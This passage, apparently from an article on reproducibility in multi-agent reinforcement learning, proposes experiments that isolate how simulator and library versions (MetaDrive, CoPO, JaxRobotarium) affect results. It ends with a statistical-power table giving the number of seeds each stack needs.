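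All of these remedies need maintenance. The foundation behind PettingZoo published a release of MPE2 in September, so the particle tasks still have active developers. The last entry in the CoPO code's changelog is an installation fix from January 2024. Old code can still be useful for reproducing a paper, because updating it to run on current software may change the result.

### An experiment to measure the effect of a stack

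To measure how a software stack affects results, researchers need to train one algorithm on one task with two stacks that differ in a single layer, using many seeds for each. Jain and colleagues came close when they trained agents on the same tasks in JaxRobotarium and the older MARBLER. The agents in JaxRobotarium reached higher returns in the same amount of time, but they also completed up to 20 times as many training steps, so the comparison shows the benefit of speed. To find out whether the software changes what agents learn, they would have to compare returns after equal numbers of steps, with the same learning code.

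Researchers could train IPPO on MetaDrive 0.2.5 and on the earlier version, with the same learning library, settings and hardware, and then test every policy on both. If policies trained on the earlier version failed on 0.2.5 but policies trained on 0.2.5 did well there, the update would have changed the task without making it much harder. If both groups did badly on 0.2.5, that version would probably be harder for IPPO to learn.

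The CoPO code could be used to test the effect of the learning library instead, because it has one implementation for TensorFlow and Ray 1.2.0 and another for PyTorch and Ray 2.2.0. Running both on the same version of MetaDrive would show whether they give the same results. Repeating some runs with identical seeds on one software stack would also help to measure how much the results vary from rounding alone.

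The number of seeds depends on how much the runs vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 5% level, each stack needs about

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation between them. The table uses Li and colleagues' standard deviations for IPPO and a difference of 5 percentage points.

| Task | Standard deviation | Runs needed per stack |
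|---|---|---|
| Parking lot | 5.7 | 21 |
| Intersection | 9.2 | 53 |
| Tollgate | 15.8 | 157 |

Both MetaDrive papers used eight seeds. With eight seeds per stack, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more at the intersection.
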